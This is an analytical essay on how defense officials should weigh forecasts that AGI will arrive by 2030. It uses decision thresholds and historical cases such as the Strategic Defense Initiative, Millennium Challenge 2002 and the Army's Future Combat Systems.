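Intelligence analysts use the term "diagnosticity" for how well evidence distinguishes between competing hypotheses. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide to their methods, gives the example of a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which disease the patient has. The guide also warns against treating an unproven hypothesis as disproved, because analysts who reject a hypothesis early stop looking for evidence that might support it. The hypothesis that AGI will arrive by 2030 is unproven but not disproved.

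An institution whose doubt carries almost no information may still be correct. In the first case above, the outsider still thinks it 80% likely that AGI won't arrive by 2030. Officials can also publish evidence, which is more useful to outsiders than a verdict. If they release the results of a test in which a model failed at military planning, anyone can judge the test, whatever the officials would have said about AGI without it.

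The ratio is hard to estimate because doing so requires a fair number of past claims that proved true, and few technologies have transformed war. With only five or six cases, an institution that doubted most of them may have been unlucky. It is easier to check whether officials' estimates change after an important result, provided they wrote the estimates down beforehand.

### Belief and the decision threshold

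What officials believe about AGI does not settle what they should do about it. Suppose that preparing costs C, and that if AGI arrives the preparation averts a loss of L. Without preparing, the expected loss is the probability of AGI, p, multiplied by L. Preparing is worth it when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as

p > C ÷ L

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which preparing costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

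Suppose an official puts the chance of AGI within five years at 5%. For $200 million, the Pentagon could keep a team that tests new models, drafts plans and trains commanders. If this work would avert $20 billion in losses should AGI arrive, the team is worth funding at any probability above 1%. At 5%, it would save $1 billion on average, five times its cost. The official should pay for the team as a hedge, a limited preparation for an unlikely event, while continuing to think that AGI is probably not coming in that time.

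The same official should turn down a $5 billion program that would avert the same $20 billion, because its threshold is 25%. If the small team would avert only $2 billion, its threshold rises to 10% and the official should turn the team down too. So people who agree about the chance of AGI can reasonably disagree about spending if they disagree about how much good the preparation would do.

By this rule, a warning can be worth heeding even if most warnings of its kind are false. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's warnings, so anyone whose precautions cost a tenth of the damage they would prevent should have taken them. Peirce saw early that accuracy and usefulness were different. According to Murphy, Peirce's 1884 paper included what may be the first formula for the economic value of a weather forecast.

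Officials have to weigh both the expense of preparing and its other drawbacks, such as the chance of provoking a rival. If waiting a year would bring much better evidence and do no harm, preparing later can be the better choice even when p is above the threshold.

### When the claimed loss is enormous

Under the rule, the threshold falls toward zero as the claimed loss grows, so it seems that anyone could justify any expense by describing a large enough disaster.

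*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth about one happy day to Pascal and the offer is worth 100 on average, so he hands over the wallet. Something has plainly gone wrong in this reasoning, and a defense official might suspect a similar error when told to fund an office because AI could kill everyone.

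One reply is that 5% is far larger than one in ten quadrillion. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that the problem requires tiny probabilities as well as huge stakes, and that people often misapply the name whenever the stakes are huge. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5%.

The case for preparing doesn't need astronomical stakes either. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only the interests of people alive today and use the cost-benefit analysis governments already apply to other policies. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the dangers from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They call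 the estimates for AI the most speculative of the three, but argue that the figures needn't be accurate because it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. A personal post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the lower estimates of a 2022 forecasting tournament, provided governments can find cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

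That condition rules out many of the worst cases. L is the loss that a particular preparation averts, which may be a tiny fraction of the disaster's total loss. Someone who wants $200 million to prevent human extinction has to explain how the money would do it. Preparing might also raise the chance of a different disaster, such as a war set off by an arms race, and the same rule would give that possibility great weight.

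Officials can also trust a promise less the larger it gets. Bostrom's Pascal at first gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will repay ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance that he will repay 2,000 times, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. This works less well against predictions about AI, because the possible damage depends on what the technology can do, not on what the predictor can afford.

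Another objection concerns the budget. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert every one that would be worth averting by itself. In their simplest example, each of two catastrophes would halve future consumption. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption, now and later, to avert one of them, and averting each costs 35%, so either is worth averting by itself. But paying to avert one leaves society poorer, and it would then give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other. It does best to avert only one. Small projects can still be judged one at a time, and a $200 million hedge is tiny beside the American economy. But a ministry that hedged against every alarm could spend a great deal in total, so it has to compare AGI with other dangers.

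### The argument for caution

The argument for official doubt has four premises. Most alarms about new technology turn out to be wrong, and the people who raise them often gain if officials believe them. Acting on a false alarm wastes resources, while officials who wrongly doubt an alarm can change their minds in time. The conclusion is that officials should doubt such alarms until someone proves them right.

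To test whether most alarms fail, one would need a list of predictions compiled before the results were in, because people remember spectacular disappointments, such as the Strategic Defense Initiative's missile shield, and forget modest predictions that came true. The answer would also depend on which predictions count as similar. Forecasts about AI have sometimes been too cautious. Shulman and Thornley cite August 2021 forecasts for four AI benchmarks. By June 2022, the best systems' results on two of them fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence range. Four benchmarks are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI will disappoint as often as missile defense has.

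AI companies clearly have a stake in what officials believe. The Bayesian test, which applies to companies as much as to the Pentagon, determines how far to discount their warnings. If a company would announce that AGI was near 90% of the time when it was and 80% of the time when it wasn't, its announcement should raise a 20% estimate that AGI is near to only about 22%. Better evidence would come from people who lose money or a job by speaking, or from forecasts that companies made privately.

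The harm from false alarms can be seen in cancelled programs and in rivals' reactions to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, adds that governments that act on AI too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. It calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". But the harm from false alarms supports doubt about large commitments much more than doubt about cheap ones, because the Pentagon can afford many false alarms if each one wastes only the budget of a small team.

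Everything then depends on officials being able to change their minds in time, which is the one premise that the opposing argument directly contradicts. The relevant evidence is how quickly AI is advancing, how soon officials have reacted to past results and how long their response would take. A summary by the law firm Wiggin quotes the safety report as saying that progress before 2030 could plateau, continue at the current rate or "accelerate dramatically". Officials would have time to reconsider if progress were slow, but might not if it suddenly accelerated. The officials and former officials who answered IST's survey were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come first.

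### The argument that doubt makes institutions late

The opposing argument also has four premises: military lead times are long, decisive proof of a new technology comes late, a country that falls behind may be unable to catch up, and institutions resist evidence that threatens them. If all four hold, a defense ministry that waits for proof will respond too late, and will wait longer than the evidence warrants.

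Budget and procurement records provide evidence about lead times, the best documented part of the argument. However, officials can buy commercial software much faster than they can build a ship.

Some evidence on late proof comes from intelligence agencies. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an analyst's essay in a CIA journal, argues that analysts are good at extending trends but poor at predicting whether or when those trends will break. In 1983 a panel appointed by William Casey, the director of central intelligence, examined the estimates that had preceded major surprises. It blamed the worst estimates on forecasts of a single outcome and a "prejudice toward continuity".

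The panel chose cases in which something had changed, so it was bound to find analysts who had expected continuity. A fair test would include all the times analysts expected continuity and were right. It is also unclear what continuity means for AI, because analysts can extend different trends. One who expects next year's military to look like this year's will doubt AGI, while one who expects AI to keep improving at its recent rate may predict that AGI will come soon.

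It is harder to know whether a country that fell behind could catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States did. AGI might differ if it sped up AI research, because the leader's advantage could then grow. Evidence on how much current systems speed up research and how quickly rivals copy new models bears on this more directly than military history does.

The claim that institutions resist threatening evidence is the one most closely tied to institutional failure, and general slowness doesn't prove it. Testing it requires comparing how an institution treats two results of similar strength, only one of which threatens its existing forces or careers. An institution that demands the same proof of both may just have high standards. But if it accepts a new sensor for its bombers after one good trial and requires ten trials of a system that would replace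 the bombers, high standards can't explain the difference.

Even then, officials may have sound and unsound reasons for the same decision. While Finley was developing his methods, the Army banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts. According to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, it did so because the observing network was limited and it feared mass panic. The shortage of observers was a fair reason to doubt the forecasts. Issuing them could have caused panic, but that had no bearing on whether Finley could predict tornadoes. If the Army had kept the ban after it had enough observers, that would have suggested that better evidence would never change its mind.

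## The Strategic Defense Initiative: official optimism about an unproven technology

In his *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (March 1983), President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on shields against ballistic missiles that the press nicknamed Star Wars. After ten years and about $30 billion in spending, the United States had no such shield.

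Many of the government's own technical experts doubted the idea of SDI before Reagan's 1983 speech, and the White House launched the program by keeping them out of the decision. SDI is therefore less clear evidence than it seems that a defense establishment can believe too much in a new technology.

### How the decision went around the Pentagon

*A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) describes Reagan's visit as a candidate in July 1979 to the underground headquarters in Colorado where the military tracks missiles. Reagan asked what the staff could do about a Soviet missile heading for an American city, and the commanding general said they could only warn the city. On the flight home Reagan complained that a president under attack could only "press the button or do nothing".

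Several people offered Reagan a third option, a defense against missiles. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had advised his campaign, founded a group called High Frontier to promote satellites that would fire projectiles at missiles. The group estimated the cost at about $24 billion and said much of the technology was available off the shelf. The physicist Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, thought armed satellites were too vulnerable and favored a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In January 1982, Teller and several businessmen close to Reagan urged him to start a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

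The Pentagon had good reasons to doubt High Frontier's plan. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, reviewed it with the group's representatives and concluded that the system would not work against the missiles the Soviets already had. DARPA's director told Congress that his staff had trouble confirming that the off-the-shelf parts existed, and that buying the system would cost $200 billion to $300 billion.

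The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Reagan the military endorsement he needed, perhaps without knowing what they were endorsing. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* recounts a White House lunch on 11 February 1983 at which Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, recommended a major research effort on missile defense. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, asked the other chiefs for their views, and none dissented. McFarlane told Congress five years later that the chiefs had meant to defend American missiles, and that Reagan had widened the aim to protecting the whole population. Two of the generals present could not remember McFarlane asking for their views.

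Martin Anderson, a Reagan adviser, later wrote that nobody suggested asking the Defense Department to study missile defense first, "because we all knew it wouldn't work". He expected the department's entrenched bureaucracy to resist anything radical. People who want the Pentagon to prepare for AGI now make much the same complaint.

Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, learned of the decision five days before the speech. His assistant Victor Reis, who had already studied space-based defenses, compared the plan to Laetrile, a quack cancer cure, and told Keyworth to resign or press for an independent review. Keyworth had doubts too, but he endorsed the plan because he saw it as a political decision and a research program, with no commitment to build anything. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's most senior technologist, had nine hours' notice. He said later that year that a working defense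 was at least two decades away and would require solving eight problems, each as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel prizes in physics, resigned from the White House Science Council because nobody had asked the council to review the proposal.

Lakoff and York opposed SDI, and York had once been the Pentagon's director of research, so their account may make the Pentagon's experts look wiser than they were. But Time also concluded that an ordinary review would have slowed the plan or killed it. Lakoff and York acknowledge that the Pentagon had a selfish reason for doubt as well as technical ones, since the armed services were apt to fear that a shield would take money from new bombers and missiles.

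### The X-ray laser

A missile defense has three chances to stop a missile. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the Eastport Study Group, SDI's own advisers on computing, explains that the first chance lasts only the few minutes when the engines are burning and the missile is hot, fragile and easy to see. The missile then releases about ten warheads, perhaps among many decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once the warheads reenter the atmosphere, the defenders may have as little as 40 seconds to stop them. Hitting the missile early is best because one shot destroys all the warheads, but the weapon has to reach deep into Soviet territory within minutes.

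Teller thought the X-ray laser could do this. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California pursued a design in which thin rods surround a nuclear bomb. The explosion's radiation energizes the rods, which emit narrow beams of X-rays just before the blast destroys them. Submarines could launch the device into space on warning of an attack. But air absorbs X-rays, so the beams could not reach below an altitude of about 80 kilometers, and a missile whose engines finished burning lower than that would escape them.

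Livermore tested the laser in underground nuclear explosions. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that a flaw in the measuring equipment had cast doubt on the results. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), an audit for Congress, found no "design flaw", though the reasons were classified, and none of the scientists named in the article disputed that the device had produced a laser beam. The problem was the beam's power, because a laser that is too weak is useless as a weapon. Livermore's earlier calculations of the power had been inaccurate, and in July 1985 the laboratory had to correct results it had given SDI officials a month before.

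In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later, in a letter to Paul Nitze, the administration's senior arms control adviser, he suggested that a single laser of a more advanced type, "the size of an executive desk", could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile in its view. This version existed mainly as theory, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion.

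Roy Woodruff, who managed the program at Livermore, drafted letters to correct both claims. His draft to Nitze called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send the letters, and he did not. Woodruff gave Nitze his views in person in February 1985 and resigned his post that October. In 1986, Batzel told Congress that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized laser.

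GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that most of the statements Woodruff objected to were similar to ones he and other laboratory managers had made. A few weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff told Keyworth that two of three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Livermore scientists who knew the work disagreed about whether Teller's claims were accurate. Officials who relied on the laboratory would therefore have heard overly optimistic claims even without Teller, though his were the most extreme. Livermore never turned the laser into a weapon, and the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

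### How far the beams fell short

The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body of American physicists, commissioned a review of lasers and particle beams in November 1983. DeLauer endorsed the review the next month. The panel included scientists from universities, industry, the Air Force's weapons laboratory and the nuclear weapons laboratories. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987) compared what each technology had achieved with what missile defense would require.

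| Technology | Achieved by 1987 | Needed for missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | Over 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | An improvement of at least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times more |
| Free-electron laser | Peaks of about 1 megawatt | Peaks of 100,000 to 1 million megawatts |
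| Electron beam guided by a laser | A range of 95 meters | Over 1,000 kilometers |
| Adjustable parts to keep a large mirror focused | Several hundred | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The fluoride lasers were closest to the required power but were among the less attractive weapons, because their long wavelengths needed very large mirrors. A working system would also need all its improvements at once, since a more powerful beam is useless without a mirror that can survive it. The Soviets could respond with decoys or by attacking the satellites, which might take much smaller technical advances than building the shield.

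Bloembergen and colleagues found too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible. They estimated that, at best, an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research. The White House had planned for a decision in the early 1990s.

In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) gave the objections of the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank where Reagan's friends had met to plan their proposal. He argued that the physicists had cast doubt on all of SDI after examining only its beam weapons, and that they had not justified their timetable. The first point is partly fair, because the panel did not review interceptors that destroy missiles by collision, and SDI was turning toward those. In *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (1987), the Los Alamos physicist Canavan challenged the study on ten technical issues, and its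 chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel, answered each one.

Later experience supports the physicists' caution about how long the work would take. The Pentagon put a powerful iodine laser in a Boeing 747, and the laser destroyed a missile in a 2010 test, 23 years after the study. The aircraft would have had to fly dangerously close to an enemy's launch sites, and the Pentagon cancelled it the following year.

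### Software nobody could test

Any shield would need software to find the missiles, separate warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the weapon had hit. In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the SDI panel studying this problem. He had worked for years on software for military aircraft and did not object to defense research in general.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer slightly increases the load on a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more, so a limited number of tests can show how it will behave. A program can work for a million inputs and fail on the next one, and a large program has far too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make software reliable by using it under real conditions and correcting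 what goes wrong. As examples, Parnas mentions programmers the Navy flew to ships by helicopter and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

Nobody could realistically test SDI's software without a massive nuclear attack, and a real battle would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. The programmers would also have to guess what Soviet decoys looked like and which American satellites would survive. Parnas argued that mathematical proof could not solve these problems, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. He expected little from the artificial intelligence of the time, which relied on rules of thumb copied from human experts, and thought such programs even less trustworthy than badly organized ordinary ones.

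Other scientists replied that Parnas was too hasty and that the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. The panel's members gave a fuller answer that December in the Eastport report. They thought technology that could be ready in several years could handle the computing, if SDI designed the software and the weapons together. Their shield would consist of groups of weapons that needed little coordination, so engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would perform. Even so, they called battle management "the paramount strategic defense problem".

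The panel's design answers Parnas's worry about complexity better than his worry about the enemy. A new kind of decoy that fools one group of weapons will probably fool every group running the same software, and testing the groups separately would not reveal the danger. The panel also had an easier goal than near perfection. It expected early versions only to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A system that stopped half the warheads might achieve that, but it would not protect American cities.

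A failure in 1991 shows, on a small scale, what Parnas feared. During the Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia missed an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and over that time a small timing error in its software had grown large enough to cause the miss. The Army had already written a correction, which reached the base the next day. Techniques for proving programs correct have improved greatly since 1985, but they still depend on someone knowing what the program should do.

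### Nitze's criteria and the bill

In February 1985, two weeks after Woodruff briefed him, Nitze set out in a speech what a shield would have to achieve before the United States should deploy it. It had to survive an attack on itself and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defenses must cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome them. If an additional Soviet warhead cost $10 million and stopping it cost $15 million, the Soviet Union could defeat the shield by building more warheads, however well each interceptor worked.

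The administration adopted these criteria, and Congress wrote a version of them into law that year. DARPA had reasoned similarly in its review before the speech, finding no prospect of a defense that the Soviets could not counter more cheaply. SDI never produced a design that met the criteria, and because Nitze had stated them before the results were in, supporters could not easily lower the standard later.

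In 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the program's goal to stopping a small or accidental attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and gave priority to defending troops abroad. By then the program had not fielded a national defense. A 1993 article by two of its former directors, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), puts spending at $30 billion. An editors' introduction to Reagan's speech gives a total of more than $60 billion by the end of the century, which probably includes the programs that followed.

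### DARPA's bet on machine intelligence

While DARPA was doubting High Frontier's satellites, it was preparing to spend heavily on AI. Its Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA planned to develop faster chips and parallel computers, use them to run programs that could see, understand speech and reason, and build the results into three military systems. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage battles.

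None of these came close to general machine intelligence. The self-driving vehicle made short, slow trips along a road and could mistake shadows for obstacles. DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s. The money did support useful work on parallel computing, speech recognition and computer vision, and related research helped produce a tool that the military used to plan the movement of forces in the Gulf War.

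Officials who remember this have a reason to be wary of promises about AI. But the initiative relied heavily on hand-written rules, whereas current models learn from data, so its failure is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It does show that DARPA doubted an outsider's plan but believed in its own, which could reflect institutional pride or simply the far smaller sum at stake.

### What SDI's defenders can claim

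McFarlane had hoped from the start that a research program would help in arms talks with Moscow, and Soviet leaders took it seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. A few months later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate them.

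It is hard to say how much SDI contributed. It probably helped bring Gorbachev into negotiations, but it also blocked the larger agreement at Reykjavik. Soviet scientists were advising him that decoys and extra missiles would defeat a shield for much less than the shield would cost. A weapon that doesn't work can still have diplomatic value as a bluff, but that value is poor evidence that the weapon works.

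The stronger claim concerns interceptors. SDI paid for early work on small guided vehicles that destroy a warhead by colliding with it, the method now used by the modern Patriot, the Navy's SM-3 and the Army's THAAD. Patriot and SM-3 interceptors have shot down ballistic missiles in combat. The United States also keeps 44 larger interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, though they have hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests. These systems justify part of the research, but none of them can do what Reagan asked for.

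Donald Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025 with the national missile shield now called Golden Dome. Its most contentious element, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning, which is close to what High Frontier proposed. This fleet does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026). Cheaper launches and better electronics have improved its prospects since the 1980s. But satellites keep moving, so most would be over the wrong part of the world when an enemy fired, and the enemy can still build more missiles.

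Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026) gives the Pentagon's cost estimate for Golden Dome as $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office's as $1.2 trillion, though the two may not cover the same system or period. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that the program's head has warned it would probably end without additional funding. In November the Senate's Republican-led appropriations committee drafted a bill that sharply cut the $17 billion request. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that the committee thought the program was putting itself at risk by relying on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills.

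### Whose judgment failed

The belief in a missile shield came from Reagan and a small circle around him, including one faction at Livermore. Lakoff and York found little if any evidence that contractors were pushing for a shield before the decision to pursue one. A common explanation of SDI is that a president, weapons contractors and laboratories all wanted the same thing and got the Pentagon to go along. That fits what happened after 1983, when billions of dollars gave companies and laboratories a reason to defend the program, but it doesn't explain the original decision.

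SDI is therefore better evidence for the Pentagon's technical judgment than against it. The doubters were right, and they also did work that habitual skeptics would have had no reason to do. DARPA examined the actual plan, looked for the necessary components and estimated the cost, and DeLauer supported an independent study that could have proved him wrong.

However, the Pentagon's judgment seems to depend on whose program it is. In 1982 its experts estimated that a missile shield would cost roughly ten times what its promoters claimed, but in 2026 the Pentagon is itself promoting a shield, and the much higher estimate comes from the Congressional Budget Office.

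Outside review was the most effective check because the White House could not keep it secret or skip it. Parnas, the APS panel and the GAO made specific objections available to Congress and the public. These objections did not stop SDI by themselves, since Congress was already cutting the program's budget requests and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. The reviews also depended on access, because Parnas had been an insider and the APS panel needed the Pentagon's cooperation. Officials in IST's survey described the lack of a similar check on AI when they complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently.

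SDI is a weaker precedent for doubting AGI itself. Lakoff and York point out that specialists gave assurances that earlier crash programs would probably work. The advisers who opposed building the hydrogen bomb still gave it an even chance of succeeding within five years. Reagan had no such assurance about his shield. Many AI researchers expect AGI, although some of them have a stake in it, as Teller had in his laser. Anyone can try current AI models on real tasks, which nobody could do with a laser that had never left the laboratory. To make as strong a case against AGI as the physicists made against beam weapons, a skeptic would have to name the abilities AGI needs and measure how far today's systems fall short.

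## Network-centric warfare and the cancelled Future Combat Systems

In the late 1990s many American officers came to believe that computer networks would let small, light forces defeat large, heavy ones. This idea came largely from within the Pentagon, unlike Reagan's missile shield, which came from outside and against the advice of the Pentagon's experts. The Army planned to rebuild itself around the idea and spent at least $14 billion on a program called Future Combat Systems (FCS), which was cancelled in 2009 without having equipped a single brigade as planned.

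### From shared sensors to lighter forces

The theory took its name from *Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998), an article by a Navy vice admiral and a technical adviser to the Joint Staff. Traditionally, a tank crew shot mostly at what it could see, and news of an enemy traveled up one chain of command and down another. Cebrowski and Garstka wanted to connect sensors and weapons so that one unit's drone could find a target for another unit's missile.

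Everyone on the network would then share the same current picture of the battle. According to *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, commanders would turn better information into faster action, and scattered units could "self-synchronise", coordinating urgent tasks among themselves. A force that always acted first would need fewer soldiers. If it could destroy enemies before they fired, it would also need less armor.

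Any of these steps could fail on its own. An enemy who hides well leaves gaps in the picture, a commander with an accurate picture may still hesitate, and a fast vehicle can still drive over a mine. Cebrowski and Garstka relied partly on studies of businesses that had used information technology to beat their competitors. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel Hammes attacked both this comparison and their prediction that outmatched enemies would have to submit. Unlike a retailer's customers, an enemy has good reason to hide and to supply false information.

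### Why the Army wanted it to be true

Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense in January 2001, made military "transformation" his main goal and put Cebrowski in charge of a new Office of Force Transformation. The theory of network-centric warfare also shaped Navy programs such as the Littoral Combat Ship, according to World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*.

The Army had committed itself before Rumsfeld arrived. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a study the Army commissioned, traces the commitment partly to the Kosovo war of 1999, which NATO won from the air in 78 days while the Army sent no unit into combat. Army leaders feared that the service was losing relevance. That October, its chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, promised that the Army would be able to deploy a combat brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, when moving armored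 forces had typically taken about a month.

The Army's tanks weighed about 70 tons, and brigades that deployed by air would need much lighter vehicles. The network theory explained how crews could survive in them. Because the theory offered a solution to the Army's most pressing problem, Army leaders had a reason to believe it regardless of the evidence.

The Army explored these ideas in war games that made very favorable assumptions about technology. Players could move armored vehicles around the battlefield in hundreds of large vertical-takeoff aircraft of a kind that did not exist. The Army eventually needed one that could lift about 30 tons, while the Marines' V-22 could lift five. RAND found that the games were good for raising questions, but that their sponsors were sometimes tempted to say the games had proved the ideas sound.

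### Millennium Challenge 2002

Congress ordered a much larger test, a three-week exercise in the summer of 2002 that combined computer simulation with live troops and cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the purpose of the exercise as assessing "Rapid Decisive Operations", a way of fighting that depended on superior information. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

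Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq. When the American side sent an ultimatum whose terms included surrender, he decided to strike first. He fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack, which Van Riper said was over in "five, maybe ten minutes," overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

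General Buck Kernan, who ran the exercise, had the controllers refloat the ships because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practice their landings and were available for only 36 hours. Restarting a simulation so that troops can train is reasonable, but the controllers also forbade Van Riper to fire on transport aircraft and ordered him to place his air defenses in the open. They began giving instructions directly to his chief of staff, and six days into the exercise Van Riper stepped down as commander.

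Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), reports one fact in the controllers' favor, that a flaw in the simulation had stopped the American ships from shooting down air-launched missiles. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by such a missile, the fleet's losses fell by only one ship. The controllers ruled that it had lost just four ships, none a major warship. Van Riper says they worked backward from the minimum number of ships the American side needed to carry on. The Pentagon released his report only in 2024, and only in part, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

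Van Riper had opposed the theory before the exercise began, and Zenko cautions that most accounts tell only his side. But Joint Forces Command also conceded in its final report, as Zenko quotes it, that controllers restricted the enemy until "the end state was scripted". Officials had told reporters that the exercise validated all 11 of its major concepts, but it could not have, because the controllers had guaranteed an American victory whether the concepts were good or bad. The opening attack was more informative, although it was a single simulated battle against a commander who knew American methods well.

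An exercise the year before had an even plainer fault. Controllers told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, though the U.S. commander never learned where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them, which the exercise partly needed to test.

### What technology explained in Afghanistan and Iraq

The wars that followed seemed to vindicate the theory. In 2001 a small number of American special forces troops, working with aircraft and Afghan militias, brought down the Taliban government. In 2003 it took about three weeks to defeat an Iraqi military of 400,000, as Brookings' *Operation Iraqi Freedom and the Future of the U.S. Military* recounts. In the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski called the progress in both countries "most encouraging".

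The political scientist Stephen Biddle thought the enemy's mistakes explained much of this success. In Afghanistan, American bombs killed Taliban fighters who stood in the open, but al-Qaeda fighters soon learned to hide. Before a battle in March 2002, American forces searched an area about ten kilometers square with every available sensor. They found fewer than half of the enemy positions that troops later identified on the ground.

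Biddle (2007) argued in *Speed Kills* that advanced technology won the war in Iraq with so few losses because the Iraqi army was unskilled. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly, shot poorly and made little use of their cities. On this view, a competent enemy would have exposed far fewer easy targets to the same weapons. One campaign can't show how much technology and Iraqi weakness each contributed, but the fighting gave little reason to do without armor. American tanks drove into Baghdad and survived hits from rocket-propelled grenades that could have destroyed lighter vehicles.

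The Ashbrook Center's *Transforming Transformation* concluded from the invasion that the military could gain a great deal by adding new electronics to old weapons. A guidance kit, for example, let existing aircraft drop bombs accurately from high altitude. By then, however, the Army was already planning to replace most of its fighting vehicles.

The occupation of Iraq challenged the theory more than the invasion had. Insurgents hid among civilians and buried bombs in roads. RAND concluded that no level of tactical intelligence then achievable could substitute for physical protection. The Pentagon put $25 billion into heavily armored trucks designed to withstand mines, while the Army continued to develop vehicles that relied on information about the enemy's location for protection.

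### A brigade that depended on its software

At its full size, FCS consisted of 18 kinds of equipment: eight types of manned vehicle, including a replacement for the tank; four classes of drone; three kinds of ground robot; sensors; a missile launcher; and a munition that could stay in place until a target approached. The Army intended to equip 15 brigades and estimated that each brigade's set would cost about $8 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $2.2 billion for an existing heavy brigade.

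The manned vehicles had to weigh less than about 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. Yet the Army wanted a brigade as deadly and as hard to destroy as its existing ones. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) explains that soldiers would rely on information to "see and hit the enemy first" instead of on armor that could withstand a hit. Software would control about 95% of what the equipment did. The vehicles would pass data to one another by radio while moving, without the fixed towers that a mobile phone network needs.

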